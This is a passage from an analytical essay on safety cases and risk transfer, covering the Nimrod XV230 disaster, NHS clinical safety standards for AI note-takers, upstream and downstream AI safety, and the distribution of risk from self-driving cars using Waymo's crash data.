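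The best argument for including the sea in the safety case is probably that it makes spills the responsibility of the people who control the well. The Review Panel found that operators tended to hire contractors to write their environmental statements and then didn't keep them up to date. Operators already had to revise their safety cases as an installation changed. Oil & Gas UK was developing an environmental plan modelled on the safety case, which would set targets for each installation and track its performance. Including spills does add to the paperwork that the people who control the well were already complaining about in 1995.

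## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case written to satisfy its authors

The offshore changes of 2015 brought more kinds of harm into the safety case, but a safety case can also fail people it already covers. The safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) maritime reconnaissance aircraft, should have identified anything likely to kill the crew. On 2 September 2006, the year after the safety case was completed, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to examine the wider causes. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

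### The fire

According to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, the first fire and smoke warnings came 11 minutes after XV230 had refuelled in mid-air. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar, but radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning. A Harrier pilot flying above them then reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

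Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay low in the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. The crew couldn't get into the bay, and it had no automatic extinguisher. In the review's executive summary, he blames design flaws from three different decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the system in about 1979 to supply a cooling unit, and made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989.

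### How the hazard got through

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which was responsible for the fleet's airworthiness, had already commissioned one. The team hired BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, for the first two phases and carried out the third itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost about £400,000.

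BAE listed the danger from the duct as Hazard H73 but never properly assessed it. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE had only vaguely recommended further work, yet it gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the job was complete. Formal rules for handing over hazards, like those for hospital software and railways, are meant to prevent this.

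Either of the other two organisations could have found the gap by reading BAE's reports. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and didn't read them carefully either. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon". QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case suggests that appointing outside reviewers for AI developers' safety arguments, as some researchers want, would achieve little by itself.

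In the third phase, the project team classified the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". Accepting residual risk is ordinary practice, but the team hadn't understood the risk it was accepting. In November 2004 a duct of the same type had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and nobody had worked out what that meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

### Who gained from finishing, and who flew

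All three organisations had reasons to want the safety case finished. BAE was earning a fee, and a thorough search for design flaws would have meant looking for its predecessors' mistakes. QinetiQ's customer was the project team, so refusing to sign would have caused trouble for the people it was advising.

The project team needed a safety case to comply with the new regulations, and it was short of time and money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the review's chapter on the ministry, describes a target to cut the defence logistics organisation's costs by 20 percent in about five years. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 you had to be "on top of your budget" rather than airworthiness if you wanted to get ahead. The team was also supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan with aircraft that had to stay in service longer than planned because their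 replacement was late. An open hazard could have meant more engineering work or fewer flights.

The crews had the most to lose from an unfinished safety case, but they had no part in writing it. Haddon-Cave found that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base in northern Scotland, had contributed to it, and very few people there knew that it existed. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after his review, reports in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that the full version was accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

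The people at Kinloss could have corrected the safety case. BAE's analysis put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. An aircraft flying day and night would take about 114 years to reach that total. But the review puts coupling leaks at 30 a year for 1988, and by 2006 there was about one a fortnight. A coupling leak was only the second most likely cause of the fire, but the RAF had also seen the most likely one. During earlier mid-air refuelling, fuel had escaped from a valve, run back along the outside of the fuselage and leaked in again through joints and seals.

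An official review team had also warned in 1998 that staff shortages and an ageing fleet threatened safety. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a ministry meeting as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". When Haddon-Cave visited Kinloss ten years later, he heard many of the same concerns from the rank and file.

In Hansson's three roles, BAE, QinetiQ and the project team made the decisions and stood to gain from finishing the safety case, while the crew bore the risk. The crew used the aircraft, so they were not third parties, and they had accepted the known dangers of military service. But nobody had told them about the duct, so they could hardly have agreed to that risk or been paid for taking it.

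### Bad work and one deliberate omission

Haddon-Cave called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", but he didn't find that anyone had set out to move risk onto the crew. He did find that BAE "deliberately did not disclose" to its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. Since the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe, they may have thought of the open hazards as missing paperwork rather than as a danger to anyone's life.

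The coroner at the crew's inquest had accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety", which Haddon-Cave thought unjustified. He said the fundamental problems were ones of "structure, culture, and procedure, not indifference". He thought the cuts and reorganisations partly explained the failures of two senior members of the project team but didn't excuse them.

Haddon-Cave said BAE Systems had been "in denial" throughout his inquiry, according to *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, a press report on his review. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), issued the day after the review was published, BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

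The crew would have been in the same danger whatever the motive, but the motive affects how to prevent the next accident. A ban on deliberately shifting risk to others would probably have done little to protect the Nimrod's crew. They might have been saved if the project team had read the reports and refused to sign while 40 percent of the hazards were open.

### "Safe anyway"

The people involved in the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, when they should have presumed it was unsafe, as reviewers of a safety case should. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a specialist's account of the review, describes how this assumption turned the work into "archaeology". The safety case's authors collected old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, rather than looking for ways it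 might not be.

Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Mid-air refuelling became a permanent feature only in about 1989, and the RAF began using the fleet more heavily in the late 1990s. Much of the record therefore came from before the aircraft had its most dangerous combination of equipment and use. Human Factors 101 adds that the Space Shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha platform could both have seemed safe on their past record the day before they were destroyed.

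Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give too little weight to the rest. An author who has to prove that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and so may miss evidence of danger. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the main published criticisms of the method.

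Leveson's argument also applies to regulators. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her view that a safety case draws the regulator into its authors' way of thinking, when the regulator should be their adversary. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs in America didn't suffer badly from the same bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), from the same discussion, an engineer pointed out that some companies submit the same argument for the same equipment under both systems. The engineer had seen no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases, but this was one person's impression.

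The Nimrod case partly supports Leveson. Its authors were supposed to show that the aircraft was safe, they already believed it was, and they rated leaks as improbable when the RAF's records showed otherwise. But that belief predated the safety case, and its authors might have filled in a regulator's checklist just as carelessly. Confirmation bias also can't fully explain H73, because BAE had identified and listed the hazard, but nobody finished assessing it.

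### Haddon-Cave's "risk case"

MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Haddon-Cave agreed that this had happened. He thought military safety cases in general had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. He noted that Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases while investigating the Ladbroke Grove train crash. One witness, an assistant chief inspector of railways, called the use of outside consultants to write the safety cases "completely ineffective".

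Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep the method, which he described in 2017 as invaluable when properly used. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to make clear that they were about "managing risk, not assuming safety". Each type of aircraft would have a single concise risk case, owned by the regulator. The regulator and the armed services would write it themselves instead of hiring industry, and would keep it up to date throughout the aircraft's life. Front-line operators and maintainers would have "a major role".

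The new name changes the top claim. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, York University specialists whose views Haddon-Cave shared, wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to identify where more work was needed. An author making that claim has a reason to include an open hazard that an author arguing the aircraft is safe would have a reason to leave out. Front-line staff could also point out a leak rate that was obviously wrong. But a regulator that owns the risk case has to judge a document it is responsible for, which is a weakness in the proposal.

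The ministry adopted only some of this. The Military Aviation Authority, established in 2010 as an independent regulator, still uses the term "safety case" and defines it as an argument that an aircraft "is safe". It makes the operator, rather than the regulator, responsible for identifying and managing the risks. The authority also acknowledges in its manual that some of the old problems outlasted the review. Audits found that people responsible for safety cases often didn't understand how to develop a robust one, and that many safety cases were collections of evidence with no argument connecting it.

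### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Haddon-Cave's view that a good safety case would have saved XV230 is plausible, because H73 was already on the list and needed only a proper assessment. But he was judging one accident with hindsight. Inquiries follow fires, not flights where a fire was prevented, so his view is little evidence of how often safety cases prevent accidents.

The Health Foundation, a British charity, looked for lessons in six industries: carmaking, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Its report, *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, describes safety cases as accepted best practice in Britain's safety-critical industries and lists potential benefits for hospitals, such as more structured thinking about risk. This shows what practitioners believe, but not that accidents fell. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, a research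 paper on the same review, called for more evidence on effectiveness and cost.

That evidence is still thin. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins wrote in 2020 that nobody had established whether most safety activities, including safety cases, were effective or worth their cost. They rejected some objections to safety cases, such as the claim that authors only write them at the end of development, but considered confirmation bias a credible concern. Habli is not an opponent of safety cases and has helped develop them for AI. Their effect is hard to isolate because major accidents are rare and industries often introduce safety cases along with other reforms, as the offshore oil industry did after Piper Alpha.

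The costs are easier to measure. Consultants' fees for a second Nimrod safety case exceeded £3 million, more than seven times the cost of the first. There is no good way to tell whether spending that money on maintenance would have made the crews safer.

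## Hospital software and railways: hazards handed to the next organisation

English hospitals and European railways have formal rules for hazard transfer, the kind of handover that went wrong on the Nimrod. In a hazard transfer, one organisation formally passes responsibility for controlling a hazard to another.

Some transfers are unavoidable, because a software company can't train a hospital's nurses or decide how many patients a doctor sees in a morning. But a transfer lets the company report a low residual risk that depends on work nobody has done yet.

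### Two safety cases for one system

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to deployers, such as hospitals and GP practices. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and a clinical safety officer. A hazard passes from one organisation to the other in five steps:

1. The manufacturer records the hazard, its causes, the harm it could do to a patient and an initial estimate of the risk.
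2. It builds some controls into the software and assigns others to the deployer, such as training staff or having a clinician check the output.
3. It estimates the residual risk on the assumption that both sets of controls work.
4. It sends the deployer its safety case report, including the controls it has assigned.
5. The deployer assesses the risk in its own setting, puts those controls in place and writes its own safety case.

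In *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, Shahidipour (2026), a regulatory specialist at NHS England, calls the assigned controls "transferred risk control measures" and advises deployers to ask for them. Shahidipour also points out that the DCB standards cover only risk to patients. With most hospital software, the clinician is the user and the patient is a third party. The standards therefore protect third parties but not users, unlike the taxi company's argument, which covered its passengers but left out third parties.

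Manufacturers can transfer many hazards to the next organisation. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, a DCB0129 document, lists 34 potential hazards, treats nine of them as implementation issues, and has a chapter headed "Hazards transferred to implementation".

A supplier may also draft the hospital's half of the argument. Concentric's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* is for hospitals that use the company's software to record patients' consent. It already states that all hazards are acceptable or tolerable and need no further mitigation. It then leaves a space for the controls that the hospital must provide, which staff can copy from Concentric's hazard log. The template saves hospitals work and they can change it, but a hospital that only fills in the blanks hasn't assessed the hazards itself.

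Medical devices come under a stricter rule than DCB0129, which lets a manufacturer rely on controls that others carry out. According to the consultancy 8fold Governance, the international standard ISO 14971 makes the manufacturer solely responsible for ensuring that its controls are in place. If the instructions tell a customer to have backup power, the manufacturer has to verify that this control works.

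### What the law requires in 2026

The two standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must "have regard to" them, a weaker duty than compliance. Parliament has allowed information standards of this kind to bind health bodies since July 2025 and IT suppliers since February 2026. The 2018 versions aren't binding in this way, but future ones probably will be. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

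NHS England also held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and all named AI among the gaps. They thought the current ways of enforcing the standards were too weak.

Many hospitals don't follow the standards. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, draws on freedom of information requests sent to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that 178 of them supplied data on 14,747 deployments. About 70 percent of these had no documented safety assurance, and the median organisation had fully assured only 25.6 percent of its technologies. A follow-up study in 2026 found that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance, according to Healthcare in Europe.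 Where the documents are missing, a manufacturer may be passing hazards to a hospital that has never written a safety case for the product, though the gap doesn't prove that the software is dangerous.

### A drug allergy the note-taker leaves out

An AI note-taker, or ambient scribe, records and transcribes a consultation, then uses a large language model to draft the clinical note. Suppose a patient tells a hospital doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. The draft describes her current symptoms accurately but omits the allergy. The doctor approves it between appointments, and months later a colleague who trusts the record prescribes penicillin.

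NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists missing critical information among the hazards of these tools. It tells deployers to obtain the supplier's DCB0129 documents, write their own DCB0160 safety case, and make sure that users review and approve any output before anyone acts on it. In simplified form, the two safety cases might treat the missing allergy like this:

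| | Manufacturer (DCB0129) | Hospital (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model leaves the allergy out of the draft | The doctor approves the draft without noticing |
| Own controls | Accuracy tests; an on-screen reminder to check the draft | Staff training; audits of notes; a way to report errors |
| Last line of defence | The doctor checks every draft | The doctor checks every draft |
| Residual risk | Low, if the check works | Low, if the check works |

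Anyone who read both documents might think the patient had two layers of protection, but both depend on the same doctor's attention.

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 patients a year mention an allergy that the hospital has no record of, and the note-taker omits it for 2 percent of them, or 200 patients. If doctors catch 99 percent of the omissions, two patients a year end up with the allergy missing from their records. If doctors catch 70 percent, 60 patients do, so the same software carries thirty times the risk. Most of those patients will come to no harm, since somebody would have to prescribe the drug, and the patient or a pharmacist might object. But the manufacturer can't call the risk low without some idea of how often doctors notice the omissions.

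The manufacturer can also lower the calculated risk simply by assuming that doctors are more careful. Raising the assumed catch rate from 90 to 99 percent cuts that risk tenfold, whereas halving the number of omissions might take months of engineering and would only halve it.

The average may also hide who bears the risk. NHS England warns that these products can be less accurate for people with some regional accents, people who speak English as a second language and people with speech disorders. A note-taker could have a low omission rate overall and still leave out many of these patients' allergies.

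### Whether the doctor notices

Most of the evidence concerns how often the software makes mistakes, rather than how often clinicians catch them. TORTUS, a British manufacturer, tested its note-taker in a programme run by Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the company reports that a filter for invented content cut the share of affected passages in real clinical notes from 2.9 to 1.3 percent. The filter is useful, but it doesn't restore missing information, such as an allergy. TORTUS acknowledges that detecting invented content and other errors that could take the product beyond its intended purpose "largely relies on compulsory user review".

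Chen (2025) studied feedback that clinicians had submitted about AI note-takers in a large American hospital system. The feedback pointed to several risks to patients, most significantly in medication and treatment. It includes only the errors that someone noticed and reported, so it can't show how many others there were, and Chen calls for further study of the absolute risk. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* reports that Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, an American hospital group, said its evaluations found multiple errors, including omissions, in each patient encounter.

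Omissions are probably harder to catch than inventions, because an invented symptom appears on the screen, while a doctor can only notice a missing allergy by remembering the conversation, perhaps after seeing several more patients. Clinicians are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. Australia's commission on healthcare safety warns of this in *AI safety scenario ambient scribe* (ACSQHC, 2025). NHS England lists the same bias as a risk in the guidance that tells hospitals to rely on users' review.

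None of these findings gives a catch rate that a manufacturer could use in its calculation, but together they make 99 percent look optimistic. Doctors also forget to write things down, so a fair assessment would compare AI-drafted notes with the ones doctors write themselves. If the AI drafts were better, that would be a good reason to use them, but not a reason to assume near-perfect checking.

TORTUS presented the risk more cautiously in an experiment on errors in AI notes. It assessed the possible harm in a "worst case scenario" in which no clinician reviewed or corrected the note. If a manufacturer put this figure next to its residual risk, a hospital could see how much of the claimed safety depends on its own doctors reviewing and correcting the notes.

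### "Liability sinks"

Critics say that such arrangements turn clinicians into "liability sinks", people who take the blame for a system's failures despite having little control over it. The doctor who missed the allergy didn't choose the model, test it or decide how many patients to fit into a clinic.

A July 2026 decision added to this concern. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) confirmed that software is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. Software that suggests diagnoses is a device, and so is an agent that files notes and orders tests without review. The MHRA also co-signed NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter asking hospital boards to ensure that users "remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving" AI-generated information.

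The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that responsibility for omissions would fall more heavily on individual clinicians and on trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals. It argued that even a summary involves a judgement about what matters, which can influence later decisions. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, other doctors and patient advocates complained that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), however, the technology trade body techUK welcomed the clarity.

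The change may matter less than the critics fear, because TORTUS's product was in the lowest-risk class of devices, for which manufacturers certify themselves, and DCB0129 applies whether or not the software is a device. But device makers also have a legal duty to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents. The MHRA expects them to reduce risk by design first and treats warnings as the weakest form of protection. An instruction to check every draft depends on someone's attention, as a warning does, though it isn't quite a warning.

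The term "liability sink" may also exaggerate an individual doctor's liability. NHS England says that a negligence claim may default to the trust if the supplier has too little cover or doesn't fully accept responsibility, because a trust can't delegate its duty of care. This gives an injured patient someone to claim against, but it gives the manufacturer little reason to improve its software.

The best reply to the critics is that deployers know their own setting and control things that a manufacturer can't. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* reports that researchers in the follow-up study of NHS compliance recognised that some risks depend on how each organisation introduces a technology. A hospital decides where the microphone goes, how the software connects to its records and how much time doctors get to read the draft. A manufacturer that has never seen the clinic is poorly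 placed to make those decisions.

But this argument only supports transferring controls that the hospital can carry out. A hospital can't retrain the model to leave out fewer allergies, and it can't rely on doctors to check the drafts if they have no time to read them.

### The railway rule

EU railway law makes it harder to transfer a hazard and then treat it as solved. Regulation 402/2013 sets out how a railway company must assess the risks of a significant change, such as a new signalling system. If the company can't control a hazard alone, it must tell the organisation that can help, and the two must look for a solution together. The hazard counts as controlled only once the other organisation has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution.

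Under a rule like this, the note-taker's manufacturer couldn't close the allergy hazard by writing that a doctor will check the draft. It would have to wait for the hospital's assessment. The hospital might reply that its doctors have two minutes between patients and rarely reread a draft properly. They might then agree on a different control, such as an allergy box that the doctor must complete before the software saves the note. Until they agreed, the hazard would stay open in the manufacturer's log.

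The drawback is that this would be slow. A manufacturer with 200 hospital customers might need 200 agreements, and each software update could reopen them. A central body could assess the hazards that all hospitals share, leaving each hospital to deal with its local ones. The follow-up study also favoured a balance between central and local assessment.

This would work only if a central body accepted some responsibility. NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* records that the agency's safety group "fully endorsed" the safety approach behind a technical guide for clinical decision software. But the endorsement transferred no risk to the group. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation remained responsible.

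The railway rule also can't make anyone assess a hazard carefully. A hospital could sign an agreement while understanding the hazard as little as the Nimrod project team understood the hot duct. The rule also doesn't give a say to everyone at risk, such as the patient or the family living beside the railway line, because only the organisations that manage the hazard make the agreement.

### Arguing about a model without knowing its use

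Many note-takers run on another company's general-purpose language model, which adds one more handover. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the model developer's work "upstream" safety, which concerns what a model can do in general, such as helping someone build a weapon. "Downstream" safety is the traditional kind, in which engineers assess a particular system in the place where people will use it.

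The same system can pose very different risks in different settings. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it has to handle frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its force. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

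Engineers sometimes analyse a part without knowing its final use, but this is difficult. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor for cars. A carmaker might put a motor on each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, or use motors only at the back, and the analysis had to allow for every arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

The developer of the model behind the note-taker could still supply useful evidence by measuring how often the model omits facts from long transcripts and reporting which accents or kinds of conversation make this worse. But it couldn't argue that a 2 percent omission rate is safe, because the same omission might be harmless in the minutes of a sales meeting and fatal in a medical record. McDermid and colleagues make a similar point about tests in which people get past a model's safeguards in tens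 of percent of attempts. Engineers who work to targets of one failure in a million hours would find that alarming, but whether the risk is acceptable depends on the use.

Developers can prevent some harms better than anyone downstream. A hospital can't stop thieves from copying the model from the developer's servers, or stop a stranger from using it to plan a cyberattack. If deployers should control the risks that only they can control, developers should too.

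McDermid and colleagues propose joining the two kinds of argument in a modular safety case, where the developer's argument about the general-purpose model would support a separate argument about the whole system in use. To connect them, developers would describe the general ways their models fail, and downstream engineers would work out what harm each failure could cause in their own setting. Engineers already search for hazards with prompts such as "omission", meaning that something doesn't happen when it should. A note-taker's manufacturer could apply that prompt to each type of information in a clinical note, and would soon consider what happens if the note leaves out an allergy. McDermid and colleagues think extending the method to general-purpose models still needs research.

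Hospitals may also need information from the developer to judge their own controls. Suppose a hospital uses a second AI to check the note-taker's drafts. If both products run on the same model, or on models with similar training data, they may miss the same allergies. Engineers call this a common mode failure. A hospital that didn't know what the products had in common could easily treat the second AI as an independent check.

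A change to one model could also make notes worse in many hospitals at once, but each hospital's safety case covers only its own patients. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators look for failures that cut across industries and share what they know with each industry's regulators. NHS England and the MHRA want hospitals to have contracts that let them address new risks when an AI model changes. Those contracts are usually with the note-taker's manufacturer, which may have little influence over the company that trains the model.

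## Self-driving cars: fewer crashes overall, and the people outside the car

Driving software, like the model behind a note-taker, can have the same fault everywhere it runs. Companies usually defend driverless cars by arguing that they are safer on average than human drivers. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) agree that a driverless car should pass this test but argue that passing isn't enough, partly because a lower average can hide a risk transfer, a change that lowers risk for one group by raising it for another.

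### How an average hides who is hurt

Suppose 100 people a year die on a region's roads, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. Driverless cars then replace all the human drivers, and the deaths change as follows:

| Yearly deaths | Human drivers | Driverless cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 80 | 20 | −75% |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Total | 100 | 50 | −50% |

The company could truthfully claim to have halved road deaths, even though its cars would kill 50 percent more pedestrians than human drivers did. Under HSE's rule on transferred risk, the ten extra deaths would only reduce the net benefit from 60 lives saved to 50.

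A developer's ordinary choice about how sensitive to make object detection could push results in this direction. Menon and Alexander explain in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* that more sensitive detection makes a car less likely to miss something but more likely to brake for objects that aren't there, which can cause a collision. Lowering the sensitivity might give passengers a smoother ride and fewer rear-end crashes but cause cars to hit a few more pedestrians.

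The pedestrians' share of deaths also triples in this example, from 20 to 60 percent, but a rising share doesn't prove a risk transfer. If pedestrian deaths had fallen to 15 and deaths in cars to 35, both groups would have been safer, but the pedestrians' share would still have risen to 30 percent. Showing a transfer requires comparing each group's risk with what it would otherwise have been.

Now suppose the company has a second design, which would lead to 55 deaths a year, 40 in cars and 15 on foot. It is safer than human drivers for both groups but would lead to five more deaths a year than the first design. People could reasonably disagree about which is better. If the safety case claims only a lower average, the first design ranks higher and no one has to discuss the risk to pedestrians.

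The company also has a commercial reason to prefer the first design. Menon and Alexander cite research in which potential customers wanted a car to put its passengers' safety ahead of other people's. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) is sceptical that firms will comply with ethical limits that reduce their profits, because firms are organised to satisfy consumers. That focus on consumers leaves out pedestrians, who may bear the risk without having bought the car.

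### The case for starting early

The best-known argument for deploying cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers is *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the think tank RAND. It describes two of the futures they modelled for the United States. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and become about 90 percent safer by 2035. They account for 80 percent of all miles after 40 years and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People adopt them faster, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

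The difference of 520,000 lives comes mainly from the delay. The cars of 2040 are much safer when they arrive, but they can't save anyone who died in the previous twenty years. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them and over the short term in most.

Kalra thought the right time to release driverless cars was probably somewhere between when they beat the average driver and when they are nearly perfect, because one bad crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the research.

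Menon and Alexander object that the total number of deaths doesn't show how those deaths are distributed, and that redistributing risk raises the question of whether everyone affected has agreed to it. They also point out that driving decisions shift from a human driver, who is usually in the crash too, to a developer, who makes most of them in advance and won't be in the crash. In Hansson's terms, driverless cars separate the people who decide from the people who bear the risk.

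Taken strictly, the objection about consent would rule out human driving too, since no pedestrian has agreed to that risk either. This is the problem of paralysis. The objection is more persuasive when a new technology leaves a group worse off than before. A 2020 European Commission ethics report, which Koopman and Widen discuss, recommended that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total risk falls. Koopman and Widen think the public is unlikely to accept such an increase, especially for groups such as children, road workers or people with disabilities.

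They apply the same reasoning to present and future road users. If early cars are more dangerous than human drivers but teach developers how to build safer ones, people on the road today bear a risk so that later road users can benefit. This is a problem for any company that deploys cars before the cars are safer than human drivers. It is less of a problem in Kalra and Groves's scenario, where the cars are already 10 percent safer than human drivers on average when they go on sale.

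Protecting every group can lead to more deaths overall. Koopman and Widen suggest that once a crash is unavoidable, a car shouldn't steer towards anyone who wasn't already in danger. Under this rule, it couldn't avoid a tree by swerving into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They accept that such limits may reduce the technology's total benefit. The hardest case is the region in the table where no second design is available. A strict rule against harming any group would keep the human drivers there, with their 100 deaths a year. That is 50 more than with the self-driving cars, which is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness.

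### Waymo's record so far

The data so far don't look like the table. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest robotaxi service in America. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compared its crashes over those miles with the number it would expect from human drivers:

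| Crashes causing injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All types | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |

Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone fell by 95 percent. Pedestrians seem to have benefited more than the average road user, and cyclists and motorcyclists at least as much. The smallest significant improvement was in front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, where injury crashes fell by 48 percent, from 169 to 88.

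Waymo did this analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The company must report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, it publishes the data behind its figures, and journals have peer-reviewed its method. To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo takes police-reported crashes in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It adjusts the human injury figures on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. It counts crashes regardless of fault, and counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the car.

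This last choice matters because robotaxis sometimes have nobody inside to injure. That can improve the overall figure without making anyone else safer, but it can't explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians.

Some of the improvement might come from the vehicle rather than the software. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which a new car's automatic emergency braking hides the added risk from its automated driving, so the car still looks safe compared with a fleet of older cars. They cite a study of a driver-assistance feature in which early adopters crashed an estimated 11 percent more often with the feature on than off. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have tested part of this objection by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 90 percent lower, so newer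 equipment is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

The results have other limits. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo also hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about four over the same distance at the American average of about one per 74 million miles. The figures separate pedestrians from cyclists but don't show whether children, wheelchair users or people with darker skin benefit as much as others. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also noted that the cars drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

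Crashes in a particular city can increase even as the rate per mile falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, while the newspaper's analysis found that the rate per mile was falling. The city is probably safer if the cars replace human drivers. Trips that nobody would otherwise have made add some risk, but there are so few injuries per mile that the extra driving would have to be enormous to cancel the benefit.

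Before releasing a new version, Waymo argues in its safety case that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". It uses the crash data afterwards as a check. The absence of unreasonable risk is a better top claim than a lower average risk, because a large danger to one group could be unreasonable even if total injuries fell. Whether the safety case protects each group depends on what Waymo counts as unreasonable.

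### Harm that an injury count leaves out

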